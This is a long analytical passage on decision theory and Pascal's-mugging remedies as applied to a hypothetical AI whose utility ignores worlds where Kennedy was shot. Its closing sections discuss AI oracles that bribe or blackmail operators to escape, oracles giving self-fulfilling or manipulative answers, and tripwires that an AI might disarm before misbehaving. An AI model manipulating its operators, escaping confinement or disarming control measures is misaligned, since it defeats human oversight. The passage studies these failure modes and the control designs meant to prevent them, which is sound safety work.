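Suzie can't affect what the world was like in 10 million BC. Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins one. Ahmed reports that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2.

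Some causal theorists reply that two of the four outcomes are impossible, so Suzie should leave them out. Ahmed answers that the theory requires her to include them, because it assigns P the same probability whichever bet she is considering. Others could deny that the past determines free choices, so Ahmed also gives a version in which the past only makes Suzie's choice more or less likely. In this version, the laws imply that some fact about the past has a probability of 20% if she takes the first bet and 80% if she takes the second. With suitable payoffs, causal decision theory recommends a bet that loses 20 cents on average over one that gains 20 cents on average.

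Another defence of causal decision theory is that the problem lies in the account of "what would have happened" that it relies on. In Lewis's account, if Suzie had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until just before her choice, when a small miracle would have broken the actual laws. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, describes the general difficulty that, if the laws are deterministic, any different choice would have required either a violation of them or a different distant past. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes repairs that would preserve the theory, one of which adds impossible worlds. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account in which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses another response, based on work by Dorr,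 which accepts that the past would have been different and so recommends the same bet as Ahmed.

Dorr's view does very little to put the 1963 assassination within the AI's influence. Suzie's choice settles P because P is about whatever led to that choice. The assassination is not connected to the AI's choices in this way. A microscopic difference in the world in 1963 could be enough to make the AI choose another plan decades later, and the shooting still happens in nearly every state that differs so slightly from the actual one. If the designer had used P as the condition instead of N, an evidential AI could make P certain just by choosing Bet 2.

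### Copies and predictions

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* argues that causal decision theory is wrong and that agents have a kind of control over things they can't affect causally. His main example is a deterministic AI that cares only about its own money. A perfect copy of it is far away and receives exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand, because neither AI can causally affect what the other does. Both end up with $1,000 when they could have had a million. Carlsmith finds this crazy, since the two are bound to choose alike, just as any message one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's.

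The same reasoning applies to the past. If the copying happened on Monday and the AI chooses on Friday, its choice settles what Monday's program was always going to do. Like Lewis, Carlsmith distinguishes this from changing the past. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, attributes much of the apparent magic to a faulty framing of the situation.

Causal theorists answer that taking the thousand leaves the AI $1,000 richer whatever the copy does. They say the same about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A friend who could see inside the closed box would always advise you to take both. But according to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, causal theorists are under pressure to agree both that you should take the two boxes and that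 someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident that a deterministic theory is true, should affirm that theory when asked. Many existing decision theories can't give both answers.

Carlsmith also considers a case closer to Kennedy's. Someone reading about prison camps in the First World War hopes that the guards were as kind as the records allow. The reader and the guards are humans with similar genes and influences, so the reader's own kindness might be very weak evidence of theirs. Carlsmith doesn't decide whether this is a reason to be kind. An evidential AI could treat its own restraint as evidence of Oswald's. Even if the whole archive were evidence against N, if restraint made N 1% more probable than it would otherwise be, the AI would give up about 1% of its stake for that increase. But an AI has much less in common with Oswald than one human has with another, so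 the true figure may be far smaller.

The AI may be unsure which decision theory is right. Carlsmith mentions an argument for taking non-causal influence seriously even with little confidence in the theories on which it matters, because much more would be at stake if they were correct. Suppose the AI averages the two readings of P(N given a), giving the evidential one a weight of one in a thousand. Broadcasting the campaign song then makes N about 1.5 times as probable, and the AI would give up as much as a third of its stake to do it.

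Carlsmith's verdict about the copies also follows from other theories that don't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses by considering what would follow if its decision procedure produced a given output. It takes into account copies of itself and predictions of its behaviour, because they depend on the same procedure. But the correlation in the campaign song case gives the AI no reason to act if its choice and its makers' secret merely share a cause. Under updateless theories, the agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. Under both kinds of theory, the agent should not pay in the scandal case.

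Neither gives the AI much influence over the Kennedy assassination. For the assassination to depend on the AI's decision in this way, somebody would have had to predict that decision and act on the prediction before the shooting. Nobody in Dallas was predicting the decisions of an AI that would not exist for decades. The makers of a simulated world might be an exception, if they worked out what the AI would do before deciding what happened to Kennedy.

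Recent events involving people who know the AI well are much better candidates. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them. Suppose the programmers decided last year whether to give the AI more computing power, and did so only if they predicted cooperation. Suppose also that the AI's utility varies only in worlds where it got the extra power, and that it doesn't yet know whether it did. The condition then has a probability of 0.9 if the AI cooperates and 0.1 if it doesn't. So even without strange physics or a tiny probability, a functional or evidential AI would give up as much as 89% of its stake to cooperate. A causal AI would give up nothing, because the programmers have already decided.

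An updateless AI sets the archive aside, which makes N probable again, but this usually makes no difference to what it does in the Kennedy case. The AI still has to choose what to do if it sees the archive, and that choice matters only in N-worlds that contain the archive. The probabilities of a faked assassination and of a successful rescue shrink by the same factor, so δ/p stays the same. The exception is when a predictor, in ordinary worlds where Kennedy lived, rewards the AI for what it would have done if it had seen evidence of his death. An updateless AI that did see such evidence would give away almost anything to earn that reward, because it would nearly always be making the sacrifice in a world worth c. This would improve the N-worlds without making them more probable.

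### How people treat a past they can affect

The AI cares about 1963 equally whether or not it can affect it. People seem to be different. Most would rather have a painful experience behind them than ahead of them, and one explanation is that they can't influence the past. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation with an online survey in *Future bias in action*. They recruited 1,462 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 743 who followed the instructions and passed a comprehension check.

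Participants imagined that aliens had given them thousands of electric shocks and now offered them one more. The aliens could travel in time, and had set the number of earlier shocks according to the participant's answer. Accepting meant there had been 10,000 earlier shocks. Refusing meant 10,100 in one version and 10,001 in another. Other participants had no choice, and compared two schedules of shocks with the same numbers. In each group, some participants said what they would choose or hope for, and others said which option was better.

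On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for pain in the past, participants who couldn't influence the past averaged 5.07 and those who could averaged 4.25. The difference was clear in the version with 10,100 shocks, among participants who had to say which option was better. There, 53% of those who could influence the past favoured the single future shock, compared with 29% of those who couldn't. But 40% of those with influence still thought it better to refuse, even though that meant 99 more shocks overall.

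## Is this the same as Pascal's mugging, and can the agent ignore tiny probabilities?

The Kennedy AI's problem seems to differ from Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous but very improbable reward. The two look alike because the AI spends half its resources on a one-in-a-trillion chance. But most of the remedies that philosophers have proposed for the mugging don't work on the AI, and some make it more motivated to change the past.

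### The mugging

The puzzle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, one arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. The number 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

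Such numbers cause trouble because they are easy to describe. One formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Adding an arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits but makes the number of victims inconceivably larger, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI, unlike a person, wouldn't dismiss the stranger, because it would have only the calculation to go by.

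*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal puts no upper limit on the value of happy days, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He refuses to trade the wallet for a promise of 20,000 livres because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

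Yudkowsky later objected, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), that these numbers are too small to make the point. He would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, and at one in 10¹⁹ Bostrom's offer is worth only a tenth of a day. The problem he meant needs payoffs that grow faster than any reasonable penalty for complexity. The expected utility of every act, not just of handing over the wallet, then becomes a sum that does not converge.

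### A motive without a large payoff

Pascal pays because the mugger offers him worse odds but a vastly better prize. The Kennedy AI is in the opposite position, because influencing the past gives it better odds of a worse prize. With p at 10⁻¹⁵ and δ at 10⁻¹², let an N-world be worth 1 more than c under the ordinary plan, and only 0.01 more under the influence plan. The expected gains are

ordinary plan: 10⁻¹⁵ × 1 = 10⁻¹⁵

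influence plan: (10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹²) × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

The influence plan has ten times the expected value of the AI's ordinary plan, even though its prize is a hundred times smaller, because it is a thousand times more likely to succeed. Pascal would never give up his wallet for a chance at a smaller prize, because he can have his happy day for certain by keeping it. The AI has reason to accept the smaller prize because its ordinary plan has only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success.

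Pascal would be in the AI's position if, like the patient with the deadly illness, he had no use for money unless he survived. If he were due to hang at dawn with a one in 10¹⁹ chance of a reprieve, and the mugger offered a one in 10¹⁶ chance of getting him out of prison, he should pay nearly everything he owns for it. The mugger wouldn't need to promise him quadrillions of happy days.

A similar case came up in the discussion of Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* (2015), a design for an agent that ignores improbable extremes. One commenter imagined somebody who is certain that the mugger's offer is the only chance in history to get an outcome that good. The commenter thought that paying would then seem reasonable, and that the real puzzle is how anyone came to have "such a bizarre state of knowledge". The Kennedy AI is in a similar position without any bizarre knowledge, because its designer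 made every other outcome worthless to it.

Yudkowsky complains in *Pascal's Muggle* that people use his phrase "Pascal's mugging" for any proposal with high stakes, even if the probability isn't low. Applying it to the Kennedy AI would be the reverse mistake, because the probability is tiny but the stakes can be as modest as we like.

The two agents are also open to different swindles. One reader of Yudkowsky's original post objected that if he took such threats seriously, anybody could manipulate him by naming a big enough number. That doesn't work on a Kennedy AI whose utilities have a modest upper limit, so a swindler has to offer it a better chance of N. If he claims to know a way into 1963 and the AI gives him one chance in 10¹³ of success, it would give up as much as 99% of its stake to him, provided it had no other scheme. If it already had a scheme with one chance in 10¹² that needed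 the same resources, it would refuse. A Kennedy AI with no upper limit on its utilities has both weaknesses, because a mugger can promise both to save Kennedy and to create 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people.

### Bounding utility

The simplest protection against the mugger is an upper limit on utility. Suppose Pascal's utilities run from 0 to 1 and his wallet is worth 0.001. The mugger can offer at most 1, and at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that offer has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The limit must not be too high compared with the everyday goods at stake, because someone with a high enough limit would still pay, as Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

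The Kennedy AI in the example above already obeys this rule. If c is 0, all its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and it still prefers the influence plan by a factor of ten. Dividing all of an agent's utilities by the same constant to fit them within a bound changes none of its choices. A bound makes a difference only if each extra unit of some good adds less utility than the one before.

Squeezing large payoffs into a bounded utility function makes the AI more willing to act on a small chance of influence. Suppose it could produce 1,000 units of goods in an N-world under the ordinary plan, but only 10 under the influence plan. If its utility equals the number of units, the influence plan is better only if δ is more than 99 times p. Now let x units have a utility of x / (1 + x), which never reaches 1. The two utilities become 0.999 and 0.909, so giving up 99% of the goods loses only 9% of the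 utility. The influence plan is then better whenever δ is more than about a tenth of p, which is about a thousandth of the influence needed without the bound.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a case in which a bound gives an otherwise normal agent something like the Kennedy AI's priorities. People live in a utopia, and their historians have good evidence that the past was equally happy, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation conspired to hide a horrible past. The choice is between a policy that would modestly benefit everybody alive if the records are true and one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false.

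If value has an upper limit, the second policy can be better. Suppose the conspiracy has a probability of one in a million. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the limit that benefiting everyone adds only a trillionth. If they are false, the world is middling, and helping a few people adds a thousandth. The second policy then has about a thousand times the expected value of the first. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and they count it against bounded theories that these also recommend strange long shots. In the utopia, the bound makes the probable worlds almost equally valuable, while the Kennedy AI's designer made them exactly equal in value.

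### Penalising large payoffs

Another remedy reduces the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would let you affect. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and gives a rationale from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can be solely responsible for the fate of X others, so a randomly chosen agent has a probability of at most about 100/X of being one of them. The X in the penalty cancels the X in the mugger's threat, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, and the agent's decision depends on the strength of the mugger's evidence.

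The penalty can make an agent reject even strong evidence, a problem that gives the essay its title. Even after the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, the person he is addressing refuses to believe that five dollars could save a googolplex of lives. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. With a prior of one in a googolplex, the person would need about a googol bits of evidence, far more than human senses could take in. The person also rejects a colleague's elegant and well-confirmed theory of dark energy because it would allow humanity to have a googolplex of descendants. Yudkowsky nevertheless knows of no better prior than one that combines penalties for leverage and complexity.

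For the Kennedy AI, the penalty applies to both sides of the comparison. If an N-world is worth the same whether somebody faked the assassination or the AI undid it, p and δ shrink by the same factor, and δ is still a thousand times p. If a rescued world is worth less because the rescue used up resources, a penalty proportional to payoff penalizes the rescue less, and the AI is more strongly motivated to act.

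Hanson's version of the leverage penalty counts people instead of utility. This gives a sceptic a reason to make δ smaller, because anyone who could alter 1963 would control the fate of everybody born since. But an AI that could shape the future of just as many people in a world where the assassination was faked would face an equal penalty there. The penalty weakens the motive only if changing the past would give the AI power over many more people than it would have anyway.

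### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, who has recently defended the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting. It lets an agent dismiss the offer from Pascal's mugger, since any sensible threshold is above 10⁻¹⁶. Its effect on the Kennedy AI depends on the threshold. The table again uses p = 10⁻¹⁵ and δ = 10⁻¹².

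| Threshold | Does N count under the ordinary plan? | Does N count under the influence plan? | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | Yes | Yes | Gives up as much as 99.9% of its stake for influence |
| 10⁻¹³ | No | Yes | Accepts any sacrifice that leaves some stake |
| 10⁻⁵ | No | No | Has no preference among its plans |

Ignoring probabilities below 10⁻¹³ makes the problem worse. The AI then ignores the chance of a faked assassination, which was its only reason to do anything else, but still considers the chance of a rescue.

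If the AI ignores probabilities below one in 100,000, a threshold Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustration, it loses its motive to influence the past, along with every other motive it had. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists the general drawbacks of excluding improbable states. Agents stop distinguishing a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a much worse one, and they won't take any bet on an excluded state. The Kennedy AI cares only about excluded states. It would no longer stake everything it owns against a penny that the assassination never happened, so it would also lose the effective disbelief it was designed to have.

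To remove only the wish to change the past, the threshold must be above δ and below p. That requires p to be larger than δ, in which case the AI would have given up less than half its stake even without the threshold. For example, if p is 10⁻⁷, δ is 10⁻¹² and the threshold is 10⁻⁹, the threshold removes the wish, but the AI would have sacrificed only 0.001% of its stake without it.

The result also depends on how the AI divides up the possibilities, a general problem that Beckstead and Thomas raise for simple thresholds. If there are ten million ways to fake the assassination, each with a probability of 10⁻¹³, their combined probability is one in a million. An AI that ignores probabilities below one in a billion would take them into account if it treated them as a single possibility, but would ignore them all if it considered them one at a time.

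Beckstead and Thomas offer a repaired version, tail discounting, before arguing against it. The agent orders each plan's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at both ends, up to some small probability, rather than dropping every improbable outcome. It compares plans by what remains and uses the extremes only to break ties. This avoids the problem of how to list the possibilities, and it still protects Pascal, who would almost certainly get nothing for handing over his wallet.

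Tail discounting doesn't change what the Kennedy AI does. Once the AI has seen the archive, every outcome better than c lies in the upper extreme, so discounting the extremes leaves only c under every plan, and all the plans tie. The AI therefore makes every decision with a tie-breaker that Pascal rarely needs, the expected value of the extremes. This ranks the plans exactly as the AI would have ranked them without discounting.

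Cibinel (2023) argues that all precise procedures of this kind, including tail discounting, either give verdicts as fanatical as the ones they were meant to prevent or produce circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, nonetheless proposes a probability cutoff as a design norm for AI agents, together with bounded utilities and calibrated priors. These would be reasonable precautions against a mugger. But for the Kennedy AI, bounding its utilities would change nothing, and a cutoff high enough to remove its motive to influence the past would usually leave it indifferent to everything.

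### Small compared with what?

The Kennedy AI disregards the assassination worlds, so a designer might try to fix the threshold by having the AI call a possibility negligible only if it makes up a negligible share of the N-worlds. The AI could then still plan normally, because some possibilities always make up a large share of the N-worlds.

The wish to change the past survives too. Under the influence plan, with p and δ as in the table, worlds where the AI rescued Kennedy make up 99.9% of the probability of N. A threshold of one in 100,000 discards neither these nor the faked assassinations, and when the AI goes on to compare its plans by their true probabilities, it gets the original answer. A threshold of this kind removes the motive only if δ is less than about a hundred-thousandth of p, when there was hardly any motive to remove. (If the AI used the conditional probabilities for the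 comparison as well, it would take N for granted under every plan, like Armstrong's denier, and would see no point in a rescue.)

There is a serious argument that the relative size of probabilities is what matters, as this threshold assumes. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* describes small probabilities as "just bigger conditional probabilities in disguise". Most people would choose saving five lives if a coin lands heads over saving one for certain. Most would also choose saving fifteen on heads over saving five for certain. Someone with both preferences should choose saving fifteen if two coins both land heads over saving one for certain, because if the first coin lands heads, they face the second choice. If they plan not to toss the second coin, then change their mind when the first lands heads, a trader can charge them once to adopt that plan and again to abandon it.

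Carlsmith repeats the step until a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives beats saving one for certain. If utilities are unbounded, the step can be repeated indefinitely, which leads to fanaticism, the view that however small a probability is, that probability of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest good. Each step requires a larger prize than the last, so an upper limit on utility eventually stops the process.

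For the Kennedy AI, the argument takes only one step, and the prize doesn't have to grow. Let M be the claim that somebody faked the assassination or that the influence plan would undo it. If M is true, the influence plan makes N certain, while the ordinary plan gives N a one-in-a-thousand chance. The influence plan would then be the sensible choice even if it used up half the stake. If M is false, both plans give c. By the independence axiom, the AI should prefer the influence plan however improbable M is, as long as its probability isn't zero. The "tiny probability" in the Kennedy argument is the probability of M, which is the same under both plans.

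An AI with a fixed threshold violates this axiom. Kosonen argues that such violations expose agents who discount small probabilities to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. She considers this a difficult challenge for such agents. The Kennedy AI could face a similar problem. While M's probability is below the threshold, the AI is indifferent between its plans, so it might arbitrarily commit to the ordinary one. If it then learned that M was true, it would give up as much as 99.9% of its stake to be released from a commitment it could have avoided without giving up anything.

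### Armstrong's anti-Pascaline agent

Armstrong published a remedy for muggings, the anti-Pascaline agent, about a year before his Kennedy essay. The agent chooses a complete policy for all its future decisions. For each policy it finds a ceiling, which is roughly the utility that the policy has only a probability ε of exceeding, and a matching floor. It treats any utility above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling and any below the floor as equal to the floor, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The bounds come from the probabilities, so nobody has to decide in advance how good an outcome can be.

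If the Kennedy AI adopts this procedure after seeing the archive, the results match the table. If ε is 10⁻⁵, the ceiling is c for every policy, and the AI is indifferent. If ε is 10⁻¹³, the ceiling is still c under the ordinary plan, but N is probable enough under the influence plan that it isn't clipped, so the AI accepts almost any sacrifice.

But Armstrong's agent is supposed to choose its policy before it knows what evidence it will see, and then the clipping fails for a different reason. At that point N is still quite probable. Suppose an ordinary N-world, where the president has an uneventful day in Dallas, is worth 60, a world where the AI rescues him is worth 30, and c is 0. The ceiling is then about 60. The procedure clips only extreme values, so it leaves the rescue's value at 30, even though a rescue is extremely improbable. The one-in-a-trillion chance offered by the policy "if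 the archive shows an assassination, try to undo it" therefore counts at full value. Armstrong built the agent to resist small chances of enormous utility, and the utility of a rescue is only moderate.

He also considers short-sighted subagents that apply the clipping to each decision separately. Such a subagent might be offered a coupon that pays out with probability 0.75 × ε, and later a second one. It turns down both, because each probability is below the threshold ε. An agent that chooses a whole policy buys both, because together they give it a payout probability of about 1.5 × ε. A short-sighted Kennedy AI could similarly dismiss ten schemes for reaching 1963 one at a time, even though a single plan containing all ten would exceed the threshold.

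Another commenter argued that the designer should correct the utility function instead of clipping it, because an agent that refuses to give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance of 4/ε is behaving as though the outcome weren't worth 4/ε. Armstrong answered that some people sincerely believe in unbounded value and still don't want muggers to exploit them. The objection is stronger for the Kennedy AI, because nobody sincerely believes that everything since 1963 is worthless if Oswald shot Kennedy.

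### The dispute over fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. In their main example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with probability 0.999, and then offers further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die shortly afterwards.

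Beckstead and Thomas use "reckless" to mean fanatical, and it describes someone who accepts every exchange. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to deny transitivity, the principle that a ticket better than a second ticket must also beat every ticket that the second one beats.

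None of these choices settles what the Kennedy AI should do. If its utilities lie between 0 and 1, it is timid, since for an expected-utility maximiser timidity just means having an upper limit on utility. It would refuse the devil at some point but still try to change the past. Timidity may even help to explain why it is so motivated to try, because an AI close to that limit in N-worlds cares more about a small change in the probability of N than about a huge improvement in what it gets there.

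This separation also means that the best objections to fanaticism don't apply to the Kennedy argument. One of these objections concerns the St Petersburg game, which offers a half chance of 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, so the game is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories, not just expected utility theory, face a version of this problem. Theories with bounded utilities don't, so a philosopher who rejects fanaticism because of this problem doesn't yet have a reason to call the bounded Kennedy AI irrational.

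Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that fanatics must constantly look for tiny asymmetries in the probability of infinite value, since it would be suspiciously convenient if these cancelled out exactly in every case. The Kennedy AI also looks for tiny asymmetries, in the probability of N, but it does so because it has no other considerations, whereas a fanatic has others that infinite value outweighs.

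*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), by contrast, argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Those who avoid it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Often they must even fail to adopt a ranking that they already know they would adopt if they learned more.

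The last of these costs applies directly to a Kennedy AI with a threshold. The AI is indifferent now, even though it knows it would choose the influence plan if it learned that M was true and would have no objection to the plan if it learned that M was false. The argument about Egypt has much less force here, because the Kennedy AI is designed to depend on a remote event and suspects that it can affect that event. Russell examines the Egypt argument in a paper on separability, the principle that what is best doesn't depend on what might be going on in distant places and times. Kosonen's survey concludes that separability conflicts with an attractive principle of dominance.

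Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) takes a more practical approach, continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then offers enough happy days to make the expected return 50% more than the value of his wallet, which is worth one happy day. When Pascal guesses the higher figure, his guess is probably too high, and given his current beliefs the offer is worth only about 0.75 of a day. When he guesses the lower figure, the offer is worth more than 7,500 days. He should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest.

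In a more realistic model, Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two orders of magnitude, and expects his own estimate to be off by about three orders of magnitude. He should then lower an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225 and raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰. This correction protects him from modest offers, but a mugger can always promise enough to overcome it. In a passage that Russell quotes, Monton likewise stresses that for any probability above zero, there is some payoff for which Pascal will pay.

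The Kennedy AI should correct both of its estimates, since it has had no more practice than Pascal at judging probabilities of this size. If it uses Russell's second model for both, every factor of ten between them shrinks to about a factor of two. If it first estimated δ at a thousand times p, the corrected ratio is about eight, and the most it would give up to change the past falls from 99.9% of its stake to 89%. The correction can also increase what the AI would give up. If it first estimated δ at a thousandth of p, the corrected ratio is about an eighth, and the most it would give up rises from 0.1% of its stake to about 11%.

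## Why would anyone design such an AI, and can the motive be removed?

An AI that ignores every world in which Kennedy was assassinated has no practical use, but Armstrong used it to explain a design for oracles that care only about the unlikely worlds where nobody reads their answers. Such an oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers. But if it thinks it can influence whether its answer is read, it may acquire the same motive as the Kennedy AI.

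### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

People who propose oracles see them as a safe way to use a powerful AI. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. It might bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it, or give an answer whose side effects eventually lead to its release. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle persuaded people playing the supervisor to let them out surprisingly often. The paper therefore makes the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would free the oracle, and that freedom would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would then give that answer whatever the question was.

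An AI can manipulate people without escaping. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true. With enough freedom in its phrasing, it may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. But someone who asks about future dangers wants a prediction that fails because people acted on it.

If the operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would have no reason to be accurate either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets round this with a random event called an erasure. Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, a random mechanism hides the answer from everybody for good. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its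 accuracy. Let E be the erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score with the highest expected value when the answer equals the oracle's real expectation of F. One example is −(F − o)². If the oracle's estimate of F given an erasure has mean m and variance v, its expected score is −v − (m − o)², which is highest when o equals m. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer can't affect m. The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody sees its prediction.

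This is a conditional utility function like the Kennedy AI's, with the erasure in place of N and c set to 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the public saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, while its error on public ones did not. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would predict 10.5 for the same company. That prediction would be correct because publishing it would raise the profit from 6 to 10.5, which is 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5.

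The design limits what people can ask. The oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, because it is predicting the result of that test. After an erasure, the operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic scorer has to be immune to manipulation, because it is the only reader whose response the oracle is motivated to influence.

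The scoring rule also determines whether the oracle has an incentive to cause an erasure. The score −(F − o)² is never positive, so an oracle that gets zero when people read its answer has an incentive to get its answer read. Adding F² to the score doesn't change the oracle's answers, but it reverses this incentive. If a company is sure to make a profit of 6, an accurate oracle then scores 36 after an erasure, so raising the probability of erasure from 1% to 100% would raise its expected reward from 0.36 to 36. Neither incentive matters as long as the oracle can't influence the erasure.

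### A miracle on a noisy wire

Another of Armstrong's posts, *False thermodynamic miracles*, uses a much less probable event to make an AI act as if almost anything were true. Suppose the operators are about to switch on a second AI by sending a signal down a wire that runs through a noisy gas. They want the first AI to plan as though the second will stay off. The second AI switches on only if it receives a particular 100-digit binary code, and erases itself if it receives anything else. The code will almost certainly arrive intact, but there is a minute chance that the gas molecules will replace it with a random signal. Armstrong calls such a replacement a thermodynamic miracle, and gives the first AI the same utility in every world without one.

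In the worlds the first AI cares about, the wire delivers 100 random digits, which match the code with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The first AI therefore acts as though the second will stay off, even though it fully expects the second to switch on. Once the second AI does switch on, the first cares only about the possibility that the gas replaced the code with random digits that happened to match it, so it changes course and acts as though this had happened. The miracle is "false" because the original code got through, as the operators know.

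The AI can foresee that it will almost certainly change course, but it doesn't prepare for this. Nearly all the worlds in which it changes course are worlds without a miracle, where preparing would not affect its utility.

One reader asked what this was for and was told that it would let operators set traps. An AI that acts as though a tripwire isn't armed won't disarm it before misbehaving. Another reader thought that people who can't build an ordinary AI without mistakes are even less likely to get such a clever arrangement right. Armstrong defended the arrangement on the grounds that it provides more methods of control if giving an AI good values turns out to be very hard.

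Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on indifference methods describes a more everyday use, in a robot that gives wristbands to guests. Humans check IDs too rarely to stop the robot from giving everybody a wristband. But if the robot's reward depends only on the guests whom a human checks, it behaves as though a human checked everybody. If a human checks a guest who looks too young, giving that guest a wristband has an expected reward of −1/3 and withholding it has an expected reward of 0, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

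All these designs make an AI careless about the worlds it is probably in. One reader of *False thermodynamic miracles* imagined a device that slightly improves the AI's ability to detect miracles, but destroys the Earth if it doesn't detect one. Armstrong's AI would use the device, even though somebody who merely thought a miracle very likely might refuse to.

### Could the message get through anyway?

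V_V objected that the oracle's designers define "unread" too narrowly. They mean that its answer is erased on one channel, but a clever oracle can think of other ways it might be read. Perhaps the users can read its mind, or perhaps they are questioning an identical copy, whose answer it controls by choosing its own. V_V argued that the oracle would consider such possibilities highly probable in the worlds it cares about, and so would still have a reason to manipulate its readers.

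Armstrong replies that, as in the Kennedy example, this depends on what the AI has seen. Until the oracle learns that somebody has read its message, it plans for ordinary erasures, in which the message is lost. Suppose one erased message in a billion leaks out. Shaping its answer to suit that case would make the oracle less accurate in all the others, so it would do this only if manipulation gained it a billion times as much as the accuracy was worth. Once it learns that people have read its message, the only erasures still possible are those in which the message leaked, and it acts as V_V feared. Armstrong's solution is to switch the oracle off or reset it before that point. The counterfactual oracle already shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

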